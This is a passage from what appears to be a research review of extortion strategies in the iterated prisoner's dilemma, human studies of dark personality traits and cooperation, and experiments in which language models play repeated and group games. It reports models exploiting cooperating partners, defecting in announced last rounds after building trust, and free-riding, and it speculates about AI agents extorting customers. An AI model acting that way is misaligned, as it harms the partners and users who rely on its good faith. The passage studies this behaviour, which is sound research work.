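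When Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund simulated evolution among all memory-one strategies, selection favoured extortion only in very small populations, of up to about ten players with their settings. In a population of two, a player's only rival is its partner, so a strategy that always beats its partner does well even if both earn little. In larger populations a player also competes with pairs who cooperate, and win-stay, lose-shift took over. Extortioners still helped these populations move from defection to cooperation. They earn the same as permanent defectors when surrounded by defectors, so they can spread by chance. Once defectors are rare, more cooperative strategies displace the extortioners.

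Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, identified related strategies that do dominate evolving populations. When payoffs fall short of mutual cooperation, these generous strategies accept the larger share of the loss. In the standard game, the generous counterpart of the 5/7 strategy is a forgiving tit-for-tat that always answers cooperation with cooperation and forgives two defections in seven. At δ = 0.8, an opponent would gain by exploiting it only if it forgave more than 3/8 of defections. Two generous players earn 2 points each per round, the same as mutual cooperation, so the strategy isn't at a disadvantage when it becomes common.

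Extortion can last if extortioners and their partners belong to separate populations, such as buyers and sellers, because extortioners then never meet each other. In Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund's model, the population that adapts more slowly comes to extort the faster one, and in one set of simulations it took more than 90% of the surplus on average. An AI agent with a fixed strategy, whose customers learn how to deal with it, would correspond to the slower population. Extortion is harder in larger groups, where the factor an extortioner can enforce is more likely to have an upper limit, according to *Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Public Goods Game*.

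### Tournaments and the recognition of extortion

In computer tournaments, a strategy can beat most of its partners and still earn few points. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2019) describes a tournament with 204 strategies, matches of 2,000 rounds, and payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. An extortion strategy with a factor of 2 won 85% of its matches but came 200th on points, with 1.82 per round, because it spent 65% of its rounds in mutual defection. The strategy that came first on points won only 23% of its matches and averaged 2.94 points per round.

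The leading strategies still extorted weaker opponents while cooperating with each other. No memory-one strategy can do both. Their designers had trained them only to maximize their score. An agent trained for its own payoff could learn the same selective behaviour, and tests against strong partners alone would miss it. As in Axelrod's tournaments, the rankings depend on which strategies compete. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran thousands of tournaments with 195 strategies and found none that did well across diverse settings.

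Knight and colleagues test for extortion by estimating an agent's four probabilities from its record of play and measuring how far they are from the nearest extortion strategy. In the standard game, an extortioner never cooperates after mutual defection, and its probability after CC equals the sum of those after CD and DC. Permanent defection also meets both conditions, so the test must include the factor. For a permanent defector the factor is −2, because the agent gains 2 points above the baseline whenever the partner loses 1. For an extortioner it is greater than 1, and both sides gain together. The factor therefore clearly distinguishes extortion from a psychopathy-like strategy.

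The method requires long records. In a 20-round example, a strategy with true cooperation probabilities of 8/9, 1/2, 1/3 and 0 produced estimates of 1, 1/5, 3/8 and 0. Some outcomes may never occur. For instance, an agent whose partner always cooperates never has to respond to a defection. Knight and colleagues fill such gaps with the agent's overall cooperation rate.

### Experiments with people

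*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) found that most people did not give in to extortion, although theory predicts that people who want money will. Sixty students each played 60 rounds against a program without knowing whether the opponent was a person or a computer. Half faced an extortion strategy, either strong (a factor of 3) or mild (a factor of 1.5), and half faced a generous one. The extortioners earned more than their human partners, as the theory guarantees, but less than the generous programs. The strong extortioner averaged 19.2 cents per round and the strongly generous program 23.7. People cooperated in 34.2% of rounds with extortioners and in 67.7% with generous programs, although both kinds offered similar financial rewards for cooperating.

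The researchers interpret this as costly punishment. A player who cooperated 10% less with the strong extortioner lost 1.1 cents per round and reduced the program's earnings by 2.9 cents. More than half of the participants said that equality influenced their decisions, and a third of those facing extortioners never cooperated in the last ten rounds.

But much of the gap could come from a habit of reciprocating, without any intention to punish an unfair division. Across the experiment, people cooperated 81.1% of the time after the program cooperated and 22.0% of the time after it defected. In the standard game, a player with these rates would cooperate in 38% of rounds with the 5/7 extortioner and 67% with its generous counterpart, close to what the experiment found.

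Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, tested whether people would give in to extortion if they knew they were playing a computer and had longer to learn. In the experiment, 256 students played against the same strong extortion and generosity strategies for either 60 or 500 rounds, and only some knew that their opponent was a computer. Extortion earned more than generosity only when students knew this and played 500 rounds, averaging 2.94 points per round compared with 2.26 (mutual cooperation earned each player 3). The two strategies earned about the same when informed students played 60 rounds, and generosity earned more whenever students did not know.

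In the long games with informed students, cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56% in the first hundred rounds to 76% in the last hundred. It averaged 68% over the whole game, about the same as the 65% with the generous program. The extortioner earned more than the generous program partly because the generous program bore most of the loss when students defected. Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect less fairness from a machine. In their data, informed students were indeed more willing to cooperate after the program had defected, as a player must do to earn the most from an extortioner. People who know they are dealing repeatedly with an AI agent would be in a similar position.

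Neither experiment shows whether people choose to extort. Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, had students play 49 rounds against each other. In some pairs, one randomly chosen player could win a €10 bonus by earning at least 10% more than the partner. In others, either player could win it, and the rest had no bonus. The cooperation rate was 55% without a bonus and 35% with either kind. In the pairs where only one player could win the bonus, 10 of the 18 eligible players won it.

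Most of these winners used strategies that resembled extortion. Their partners often retaliated, but the extortioners did not become more cooperative. They earned less from the game itself than the generous-looking players in the pairs without a bonus, so extortion was profitable only because of the €10. Becks and Milinski based this classification on patterns in payoffs and cooperation, and they acknowledge that they could not formally prove strict extortion when both players could win. Still, the bonus rewarded scoring higher than the partner, which extortion guarantees, and no one seemed to extort without it.

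The three results differ because of what the partner believes about its opponent and what the extortioner is paid for. A partner who knows the opponent is a machine gives in after enough practice, but one who thinks it may be a person tends to answer defection with defection. The extortioner then does worse than a generous player unless it is paid for winning.

People can also extort profitably without a bonus if their position allows it. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, used a related game in which only one role could extort and partners changed every round. When partners saw only the extorting player's last move, none of the 27 players who could extort averaged more than the payoff from mutual cooperation. When partners saw how often the player had cooperated so far, 10 of 29 did. The visible record let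 players build a reputation for cooperating just often enough, and partners could punish anyone who fell below that level. This discouraged the slide into permanent defection that undermines extortion in theory.

In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, 13 players in a stronger position extorted their partners and earned 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for those in the same position who did not. People may also want their representatives to extort others. Participants in *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* voted for representatives who mainly pursued their own subgroup's success, and owners could likewise choose AI agents that bargain mainly for the owner's gain.

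### Language models

A brief search found no tests of whether language models extort others or give in to extortion. The fixed opponents in Affonso's experiments follow deterministic rules, so none plays the 5/7 strategy, which has to randomize. A researcher could add such an opponent with a few lines of code. A model that plays tit-for-tat should end up in mutual defection with it, while one that always cooperates should average 10/7 points per round. Matches of ten or fifteen rounds would leave a model little time to discover that cooperating earns more, because the students in Wang and colleagues' experiment needed hundreds of rounds.

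Extortion by a model would be harder to establish. Payne and Alloui-Cros already calculated the four probabilities that Knight and colleagues' method requires, but a model that occasionally defects after mutual cooperation could be extorting its partner or playing inconsistently. Testing the model against partners that cooperate at different fixed rates would help distinguish the two, because an extortioner's surplus should be the same multiple of each partner's surplus.

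## Experiments with people who score high on psychopathy or Machiavellianism

Researchers test whether people high in psychopathy or Machiavellianism exploit cooperative partners more than others do by giving people a questionnaire and then having them play economic games. If the two strategies match the traits they are named after, people high in psychopathy should defect even when it hurts them later, and people high in Machiavellianism should defect mainly when they can avoid punishment. Jones (2017) made the same prediction about psychopathy in the case of cheating, reasoning that people with psychopathic traits have difficulty resisting an immediate reward even when the risk of punishment is high.

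The two usual psychopathy questionnaires are the Levenson scale and the Psychopathic Personality Inventory. The Levenson scale has 26 statements, such as "I often admire a really clever scam". It separates primary psychopathy (selfishness and manipulation) from secondary psychopathy (impulsivity and antisocial acts). The Inventory has more subscales, including fearless dominance, coldheartedness and, confusingly, "Machiavellian egocentricity".

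### Psychopathy in the prisoner's dilemma

Rilling, Glenn and colleagues (2007), in *Neural Correlates of Social Cooperation and Non-Cooperation as a Function of Psychopathy*, scanned the brains of 30 people from a university community while they played two 20-round games. A program chose the partner's moves, though participants thought they were playing against people they had just met. The program always answered cooperation with cooperation, and it answered defection with defection 67% of the time. Psychopathy scores did not significantly predict cooperation across the whole sample. Among the 15 men, higher scores on the Levenson psychopathy scale were associated with fewer cooperative choices (r = −0.58) and a lower chance of cooperating after mutual cooperation (r = −0.64).

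With only 15 people, the first of those correlations is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to −0.84. Among the 15 women it was −0.13, and the difference between the two groups could easily be chance. The participants also filled in the Inventory, but none of its scores correlated significantly with their play.

High scorers tended to defect on a cooperating partner and then return to cooperation just as the partner retaliated. With the standard payoffs, a defection against this program gains 1 point but loses an expected 0.67 × 2 = 1.33 points in the next round. A player who strictly followed the psychopathy-like strategy would also take that gain, but would not go back to cooperating. When their cooperation went unreturned, high scorers also showed less activity in the right amygdala, a brain region involved in learning from unpleasant outcomes, but only with partners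 the experimenters had presented as members of another group.

The largest effect comes from criminal psychopaths in high-security psychiatric hospitals. In *Diminished cooperativeness of psychopaths in a prisoner's dilemma game yields higher rewards*, Mokros, Menner and colleagues (2008) estimated an odds ratio of 7.86 between defection and being a psychopath. At that odds ratio, if a healthy adult defected in half of all rounds, a patient would defect in 89%. The patients also earned more than healthy adults and exploited their partner more strongly.

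According to a summary by Balbuena and colleagues, 24 patients and 24 men from the general population played against a program using tit-for-two-tats, which is unusually easy to exploit because it defects only after two defections in a row. With the standard payoffs, a player who alternates between defecting and cooperating never triggers a defection and averages 2.5 points per round, compared with 2 for steady cooperation. A player who always defects gets 3 points in each of the first two rounds and 1 point in every later round. The patients' higher earnings therefore fit selective defection, which is closer to the Machiavellian strategy, better than constant defection.

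In *Psychopathy and Economic Behavior Among Prison Inmates*, however, inmates cooperated in 55% of their prisoner's dilemma choices. They also played a trust game, in which one player entrusts money to another, who can reward the trust or keep the gains. Trusted players reciprocated in about two thirds of their choices. Balbuena and colleagues report that inmates with higher psychopathy scores cooperated and reciprocated less.

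The effect almost disappears in the general population. In *The effect of psychopathy on cooperative strategies in an iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Testori, Harris and colleagues, 2019), 192 people played 30 rounds as the owner of an electronics shop who could keep the standard price or undercut a competitor. The competitor was again a tit-for-two-tats program, but it defected in the last two rounds. Fearless dominance was the only subscale that consistently predicted less cooperation. Its correlation with cooperation was −0.17, which accounts for about 3% of the differences in cooperation between players.

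Testori and colleagues also estimated which known strategy best described each player. Constant defection, the psychopathy-like strategy, best described more than half of them. Its correlations with fearless dominance, impulsivity and coldheartedness were between −0.06 and 0.12, and none was significant at the 5% level. Players whose moves looked psychopathic therefore hardly differed from the other players on these psychopathic traits.

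Balbuena and colleagues tested 448 male students on the Levenson scale, then had 31 from the top quarter and 29 from the bottom quarter play 40 rounds in pairs. Comparing such different groups should have made a difference easy to find. The odds of defection were 1.35 times as high for the high scorers, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.74 to 2.47. This is a null result, but it doesn't rule out a doubling of the odds. Pairs of low scorers defected about as often as pairs of high scorers.

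High scorers defected 78% of the time after their partner had defected, and low scorers 68%. In first rounds and after a partner's cooperation, high scorers defected 42% of the time and low scorers 45%. Balbuena and colleagues conclude that psychopathy may deter exploitation because it makes people punish harder. Their significance test for retaliation treats every round as independent, but rounds played by the same pair are not, so the evidence is weaker than the test result suggests. High scorers also did not win more points on average (73.5, compared with 74.0 for low scorers). The paper's finding that they earned more comes from a regression that controls for whether the player defected, among other things.

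### When the partner can punish

Osumi (2019), in *Mediating role of attenuated physiological arousal*, directly tested a prediction like Jones's by comparing two games in which players divide money. In a dictator game, one player decides the division and the other must accept it. In an ultimatum game, the other player can reject the offer, and then neither gets anything. A player who ignores consequences should make the same offers in both games.

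The 35 participants made very unfair offers, which left the partner 10% or nothing, 60% of the time in the dictator game and 37% of the time in the ultimatum game. In both games, each standard deviation increase in primary psychopathy predicted a rate about 13 percentage points higher. But the threat of rejection in the ultimatum game reduced very unfair offers by about the same amount whatever a person's score. *Selective Fair Behavior as a Function of Psychopathic Traits*, which used imaginary money, had also found lower offers to strangers in both games.

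Osumi's measurements of skin conductance, which rises with arousal, make this more puzzling. When low scorers faced possible rejection, their arousal increased with the unfairness of the offer they were about to make. High scorers showed no such increase, yet their offers became fairer by as much as the low scorers' did. They seem to have responded to the threat without the arousal that, according to theories of psychopathy, normally restrains unfair behaviour. However, a sample of 35 could reveal only a fairly large difference in sensitivity to punishment.

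*The Influence of Opponent Strategy and Psychopathic Traits* describes an experiment in which 177 undergraduates played long prisoner's dilemma games against programs that ranged from very harsh to very lenient. Balbuena and colleagues cite evidence from research of this kind that fearless dominance helps against forgiving opponents and hurts against harsh ones. This pattern suggests that people high in the trait don't adjust enough to their opponents and keep trying to exploit them even when they keep losing.

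Gervais, Kline and colleagues (2013) argue in *The strategy of psychopathy* that psychopathic traits in ordinary people lead to selective defection. They let participants talk to each other, then surprised them with a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. People high in primary psychopathy defected more when their partner had interrupted them often, or when the conversation had given no sign that the two would meet again. *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, which draws on the same conversations, describes those signs as common ground, such as a shared acquaintance or academic major. In that study, observers could not reliably tell which speakers had defected, which is a problem for Mealey's idea that people keep cheaters rare by learning to spot them.

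The game ruled out punishment, so a player who cared only about money should have defected on everyone. The effects of interruptions and common ground don't fit that pattern. The first looks more like a grudge than a calculation. The second is closer to Machiavellian reasoning, because it depends on the prospect of future dealings.

### Machiavellianism and the shared core of the traits

The evidence on Machiavellianism fits the definition more closely. *Caring across Boundaries versus Keeping Boundaries Intact* summarizes two experiments. In the first, a public goods game, people high in Machiavellianism earned more than low scorers by constantly watching the other players and adjusting their moves. In the second, participants divided resources between themselves and another person. High scorers gave the least when the other person could not punish them, but gave much more when punishment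 was possible, and they ended up with more money. Their brain activity also suggested that they were especially sensitive to signs of punishment.

It is harder to show that the two traits produce different behaviour, because their questionnaires overlap. *The psychopath's dilemma* (Curry, Chesters and Viding, 2011) found that in one-shot games only some subscales of the psychopathy inventory were associated with less cooperation, especially Machiavellian egocentricity. The same subscale predicted selfish choices in the experiment by Mokros and colleagues. Some of the effect these studies attribute to psychopathy may therefore be due to Machiavellianism.

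Larger datasets show a similar pattern. *When artificial minds negotiate* (Ferraz, Olah and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2020 meta-analysis by Thielmann and colleagues found only weak or inconsistent links between the separate dark traits and behaviour in the ultimatum game. Hilbig and Thielmann (2025) used a single score, the Dark Factor, for what aversive traits have in common. This score predicted selfish choices in ten preregistered studies with more than 10,000 participants and eight games, and adding the individual traits improved the predictions little.

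In one of those games, about 81% of 2,079 people offered an equal split rather than keeping 80% for themselves. Each additional unit of the Dark Factor roughly halved the odds of an equal split, which would lower the share from 81% to about 68%. This effect is substantial, and the estimate is far more reliable than a correlation among 15 men.

The data thus support a general tendency towards selfishness much better than two types of exploiter. Ferraz and colleagues cite Bereczkei and Czibor (2014), in which Machiavellians tended to maximize their payoffs and psychopaths tended to misjudge the situation. But misjudging the consequences of a defection is different from disregarding them, as the psychopathy-like strategy does. Few people high in psychopathy seem to play that unchanging strategy, though it is a useful extreme case for classifying an agent's moves.

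### Empathy, moral choice and deception in 318 people

Lulla and colleagues measured all three dark traits in the same people. They recruited 318 adults aged 19 to 77 on the online platform Prolific, and 277 completed every task. Participants filled in a 27-item questionnaire on the Dark Triad and a 36-item questionnaire on empathy, which has three scales: cognitive empathy, affective resonance (sympathy and concern for others) and affective dissonance (reactions such as joy at someone else's pain). Judging by the direction of the results, a low dissonance score means more of that joy.

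Participants also judged 20 moral dilemmas. In half of them, a harmful act served a greater good, and in the other half the harm was unacceptable by any standard. In a deception task, they had private information about payoffs and sent a message to someone who didn't have it. In three of the six trials, a lie earned the sender more and the receiver less. Other tasks measured gambling, risk-taking and the ability to seize resources from a computer opponent.

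Lulla and colleagues then used LASSO, a form of regression that drops weak predictors, to predict each trait from the other measures. The table lists selected coefficients for standardized predictors. The last row shows the share of variation each model predicted in participants whose data were not used to fit it.

| | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affective dissonance | −0.20 | −0.16 | −0.31 |
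| Affective resonance | −0.20 | 0.03 | −0.13 |
| Cognitive empathy | dropped | 0.14 | dropped |
| Accepting harm for a greater good | 0.13 | dropped | dropped |
| Lies that cost the receiver | dropped | 0.09 | dropped |
| Variation predicted | 26% | −9% | 54% |

Psychopathy was the easiest trait to predict, but the model retained only the two affective empathy scales, gender and age, and no behavioural tasks. Because empathy and psychopathy were both measured by questionnaire, the link between them may partly reflect how people describe themselves.

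Lying, the closest thing in the study to exploitation, was associated with narcissism, the trait that seemed least relevant to a game for points. This result is fragile, because the negative figure in the last row means that the narcissism model predicted less accurately for new people than guessing the average would have. The paper's abstract describes affective dissonance as the central deficit connecting the traits, but affective resonance was the most central measure in the network analysis (1.21, against 1.00 for dissonance). The study did not include a repeated social dilemma, so it can't show whether any of the traits makes people more or less responsive to retaliation.

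### People playing against machines

People tend to cooperate less with machines than with other people, whatever their personality. In *The Prisoner's Dilemma paradigm provides a neurobiological framework*, participants cooperated 45.9% of the time with partners they believed were human and 34.1% of the time with computers. Testori and colleagues had all their participants play against a computer but told half of them that it was a person. Those who knew it was a computer were less likely to keep cooperating once they had started, and this difference did not depend on their psychopathy scores.

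People may cooperate less with a machine because they expect it to defect and want to protect themselves, or because they expect it to cooperate and feel no guilt about exploiting it. Asking players to predict the machine's move before choosing their own would help distinguish these explanations. In Testori and colleagues' experiment, the program never defected first until the last two rounds, so players who broke off cooperation were mostly exploiting it in practice, whatever they had expected. Knowing that the partner is a machine does not always make people less cooperative. In Wang and colleagues' study, students who knew they were playing a program eventually gave in to its extortionate strategy.

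### From human traits to AI agents

The money in these games was often trivial. Balbuena and colleagues paid participants $5 plus 1 cent per point. The average player earned about 74 cents from the game, and perfect cooperation would have earned a dollar. People who would betray a business partner for a fortune may not bother to defect for a few cents, and those who do defect in the laboratory may be competing for points rather than money.

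The samples also make it hard to generalize. Students rarely have extreme scores, and offenders differ from the general public in many ways besides psychopathy. Rilling and colleagues give severe substance use and a history of physical abuse as examples, either of which could affect how a person plays. Questionnaires also rely on people who may be manipulative to describe themselves honestly.

Even experiments with larger stakes and better samples would not justify applying the results to language models. A person's questionnaire answers can predict their moves in a game because the same emotions, habits and experiences affect both. A model's answers and moves both come from its training and prompt, but they may not be related in the same way. Even among people, psychopathy scores accounted for only a few percent of the differences in cooperation in the largest repeated-game experiment described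 here. Researchers would have to measure the relationship again for each model by comparing its questionnaire answers with its play against partners that retaliate and partners that do not.

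## Experiments with unmodified language models in repeated and group games

Researchers can find out how a language model treats a cooperating partner by having it play games and counting its moves, without using a questionnaire. In these experiments they don't assign the models a personality, although in one they tell the models whether to favour themselves or the group.

Early studies mostly found differences in how models respond to defection. In *Nicer than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2025) had models play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against programs that defected at various rates. Meta's Llama 2 rarely defected first and forgave its opponent as long as defections were infrequent. In *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models*, by contrast, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-4 never cooperated again after its partner defected once. This strategy,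 known as grim trigger, is harsh, but it does not harm a partner who keeps cooperating.

### Matches with an uncertain end

Payne and Alloui-Cros placed language models in an evolving population of classic strategies. Six of their seven tournaments began with 24 agents: two copies each of a Gemini model, an OpenAI model and ten programs such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Every agent played every other agent. After each round, a match ended with a probability stated in the prompt, and no match lasted more than 30 rounds. The payoffs were the standard 5, 3, 1 and 0, which put the threshold for cooperation at δ = 1/2. High-scoring strategies then gained copies while low-scoring ones lost them, and the new population played again, for five phases in all.

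The table shows three of the tournaments with the more advanced models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini.

| Chance of ending | Model | Cooperates overall | Defects after mutual cooperation | Cooperates after only the partner defected | Cooperates after defecting alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Gemini | 85.2% | 0.8% | 3.4% | 20.2% |
| 10% | GPT-4o mini | 87.6% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 33.3% |
| 25% | Gemini | 76.8% | 1.9% | 1.7% | 12.8% |
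| 25% | GPT-4o mini | 87.1% | 0.5% | 18.5% | 55.9% |
| 75% | Gemini | 2.2% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 75% | GPT-4o mini | 95.7% | 0% | 16.7% | Never defected alone |

Payne and Alloui-Cros describe Gemini as ruthless. In the tournaments with longer matches, that description rests mainly on how Gemini played after cooperation had broken down. It almost never forgave a defection, and it usually kept defecting after a successful defection of its own. But both models nearly always continued mutual cooperation once they had it.

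When a match has a 75% chance of ending after each round, even grim trigger's permanent retaliation can't deter a player focused on maximizing its points, and Gemini defected in almost every move. Seven of the ten classic programs open with cooperation, so many of Gemini's early defections exploited a cooperating partner. Gemini's 100% defection rate after mutual cooperation rests on very few cases, because it hardly ever cooperated. By the end, 16 of the 24 agents were copies of Gemini and the other eight played suspicious tit-for-tat, which opens with a defection.

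GPT-4o mini cooperated more in these short matches than in the long ones, and had died out by the third phase. Its average score of 2.17 points per move was still close to Gemini's 2.21, probably partly because Gemini's average includes the later phases, when it mostly played other defectors.

The benefit of exploitation was less clear in longer matches. When matches had a 25% chance of ending, the population didn't change over the five phases. When the chance was 10%, GPT-4o mini gained a copy and Gemini did not. Gemini cooperated in only 70% of its moves against grim trigger, a partner that a careful Machiavellian player would never provoke in a long match. It averaged 21.9 points in those matches, while constant cooperation would have earned an expected 28.7. Some of that gap may be luck, since there were only 20 matches and their length was random.

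Payne and Alloui-Cros also had two language models classify a tenth of the players' rationales for their moves. In the 75% tournament, 146 of 148 Gemini rationales referred to how long the match might last, compared with 3 of 10 from GPT-4o mini. One of GPT-4o mini's rationales mentioned the 75% chance of ending but still recommended cooperation to build trust. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that the reasoning drives the decisions. The correlation is consistent with this, but a model's general tendency could also produce both the rationale and the move. Editing the rationale before the model chooses would test this better.

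In the seventh tournament, Gemini and GPT-4o mini played against Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, a random player, and a program that infers its opponent's strategy. Each match had a 10% chance of ending after each round. All three language models cooperated in more than 92% of their moves. After mutual cooperation, Claude defected 1.3% of the time, Gemini 0.8% and GPT-4o mini 0.4%. They differed much more in forgiveness. After a round in which only the partner had defected, Claude cooperated 62.6% of the time, GPT-4o mini 47.3% and Gemini 9.1%.

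Claude was forgiving enough to make exploitation profitable. It cooperated 39.7% of the time after mutual defection. If its cooperation rates held, Claude would cooperate in about 51% of rounds against a partner that always defected. That partner would average 3.06 points per round, slightly more than the 3 points from mutual cooperation, but only about 1.9 against GPT-4o mini. Gemini's overall cooperation rate of 92.5% suggests that it mostly did not exploit Claude this way. Claude rose from four copies to five, GPT-4o mini fell from four to three, and Gemini rose to six.

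Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so the population results could easily differ in a second run. The response rates in the longer matches are more reliable because they are based on many more decisions.

### Ten announced rounds

Affonso told the models that most games would last ten rounds, which lets a Machiavellian player defect in the last round without retaliation. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played each other, copies of themselves and scripted strategies, with five trials per pairing. Nine frontier models played only the scripted strategies, with one trial each. The cooperation rates, including the overall range from 1.5% to 71.5%, combine results from ten games. These are four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games and three others, including one about a shared resource and one about a restaurant bill that diners split equally.

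| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% | 88.7% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.8% | 5.5% | 1.0% | 12.5% | 6.1% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

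GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash come closest to the psychopathy-like strategy because they rarely cooperated even with a partner who had just cooperated. Gemini 3 Pro's play looks Machiavellian. Affonso compares it to a known equilibrium in which a player builds a reputation for cooperation and exploits it at the end. GPT-4.1 did almost the same thing, so last-round exploitation isn't unique to Google's models.

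Claude Opus 4.6 behaved like a conditional cooperator. It cooperated in 56.9% of last rounds, a rate lowered by the many scripted opponents that defect, since it rarely cooperated after a defection. More tellingly, its cooperation did not fall between the ninth and tenth rounds, though Claude Sonnet 4.5's nearly halved. People typically cooperate in only 10–20% of last rounds in such games, according to Affonso.

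Affonso suggests that the newer Claude models treat cooperation as a terminal value, meaning something worth pursuing for its own sake, but concedes that they may simply not apply backward induction to these decisions. In either case, the models would make the same moves until someone pointed out the chance to gain by defecting in the last round. A model that had overlooked this chance might then take it, while a conditional cooperator that values cooperation for its own sake would still keep its word.

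The results may also generalize poorly to other kinds of interaction. Models that cooperated more did not demand less in Affonso's bargaining games, and none of the prisoner's dilemma games involved promises that a model could break.

### Reasoning and free-riding

Reasoning models are language models trained to work through long intermediate steps before answering. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that these models become free-riders in public goods games. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) similarly contrasts spontaneous generosity with the selfishness that follows from calculation.

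Better reasoning can be expected to reduce cooperation in a single-round public goods game, because a model that works through the payoffs is more likely to discover that keeping its money is the dominant choice. The same argument predicts more cooperation when a partner can retaliate and the game is likely to continue, because cooperating then gives the higher payoff. Better reasoning should therefore make a self-interested player more sensitive to its situation, which only sometimes means more selfish.

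Affonso's data allow a direct comparison because they include three pairs of models with and without extended reasoning. The first two pairs each contain two versions of the same model, and the third contains two related models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

| Standard and reasoning model | Overall cooperation | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, without and with thinking | 39.8%, 39.3% | 68.5%, 67.9% | 5.1%, 3.7% |
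| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without and with thinking | 28.5%, 26.5% | 54.0%, 50.1% | 11.1%, 6.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1 | 31.0%, 36.6% | 54.8%, 50.7% | 8.8%, 22.8% |

Overall cooperation barely changes in the first two pairs and rises in the third, but DeepSeek R1's higher rate comes entirely from cooperating more often after a defection. After a partner had cooperated, the reasoning model cooperated slightly less in all three pairs, by 0.6, 3.9 and 4.1 percentage points. This is the measure closest to exploitation, but the differences could be due to chance because rounds of the same match are not independent observations.

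Models can also defect without extended reasoning. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 Nano, neither of which is a reasoning model, cooperated in 8.3% and 15.1% of their moves. GPT-5 Nano is a less clear example. Affonso lists it as a standard model, but OpenAI's GPT-5 models can reason internally before they answer. Cooperation among OpenAI's small models also began to decline before the GPT-5 generation, with GPT-4.1 Mini cooperating in 38.5% of its moves.

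The claim that better reasoning means less cooperation holds for some models in public goods games, but not in general. The gaps within Affonso's pairs are at most six points overall, while models from different developers differ by tens of points. Other differences in training seem to matter more than the reasoning steps.

### Shared resources and populations of hundreds

In GovSim, a simulation by Piatti and colleagues, language-model agents harvest from a shared resource that regrows only if they leave enough of it, so the damage from overharvesting accumulates. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) cites GovSim as evidence that societies of such agents overuse common resources. Backmann and colleagues adapted the GovSim framework to the prisoner's dilemma in MoralSim, which puts agents in situations where the profitable choice conflicts with an ethical one.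 These richer settings are closer to real decisions than a payoff table is, but they make it harder to tell selfishness from a failure to understand how the resource regrows.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reduced that problem by having models write their strategies in advance. Each model described a strategy in words, then turned it into a program that chose moves based on the history of play. The prompt asked for either a collective attitude, with words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", or a selfish one, with words such as "opportunistic" or "self-interested". Three models each wrote 512 strategies per attitude for each of three games: a public goods game, a shared-resource game, and a game in which at least half of the group must contribute to avert a disaster.

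Collective strategies cooperated far more often than selfish ones. Over all possible histories of a short four-player public goods game, the cooperation rates for collective and selfish strategies were 68% and 8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 67% and 9% for GPT-5.4 Mini, and 39% and 14% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. A group made up only of Gemini's selfish strategies still did well in the public goods game, while a group of GPT's came close to the worst possible result. Gemini's selfish strategies cooperated far more than the other models' in every round except the last.

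Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users, each with an assistant that combined one of the three models with one of the two attitudes. Users tended to copy the choices of others whose assistants earned more. The table shows where the population ended up when assistants played in groups of 4 or 64. Welfare runs from 0% for the lowest possible total payoff to 100% for the highest.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
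|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Averting a disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to chance variation in who plays with whom. A group of four will sometimes consist only of collective strategies, and its members then earn enough for others to copy them. Group size also changes the payoffs in the public goods game, which doubles each contributed unit and divides it equally among the group. A contributor gets back 0.5 units in a group of 4 but only about 0.03 in a group of 64, and so loses almost twice as much in the large group. In both sizes, strategies can respond only to the number of others who cooperated, so they can't direct retaliation at the free-riders alone.

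The models behaved selfishly here because of an instruction, so their behaviour shows little about how they would play without one. But the simulation shows how exploitation could spread without anyone intending it, if users switch to whichever setup earns more.

### A group that must reach a target

Huynh and colleagues studied a collective-risk game without assigning attitudes to the models. Six players each start with 40 units and contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. Players keep their remaining units if the pool reaches 120; otherwise, they all lose them with probability p.

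If every player contributes an equal share of the target, 20 units, each keeps 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each player expects 40(1 − p). These payoffs are equal at p = 1/2, so the group does best by contributing nothing below that risk and exactly 120 units above it. At p = 0, contributing lowers a player's own payoff and helps nobody.

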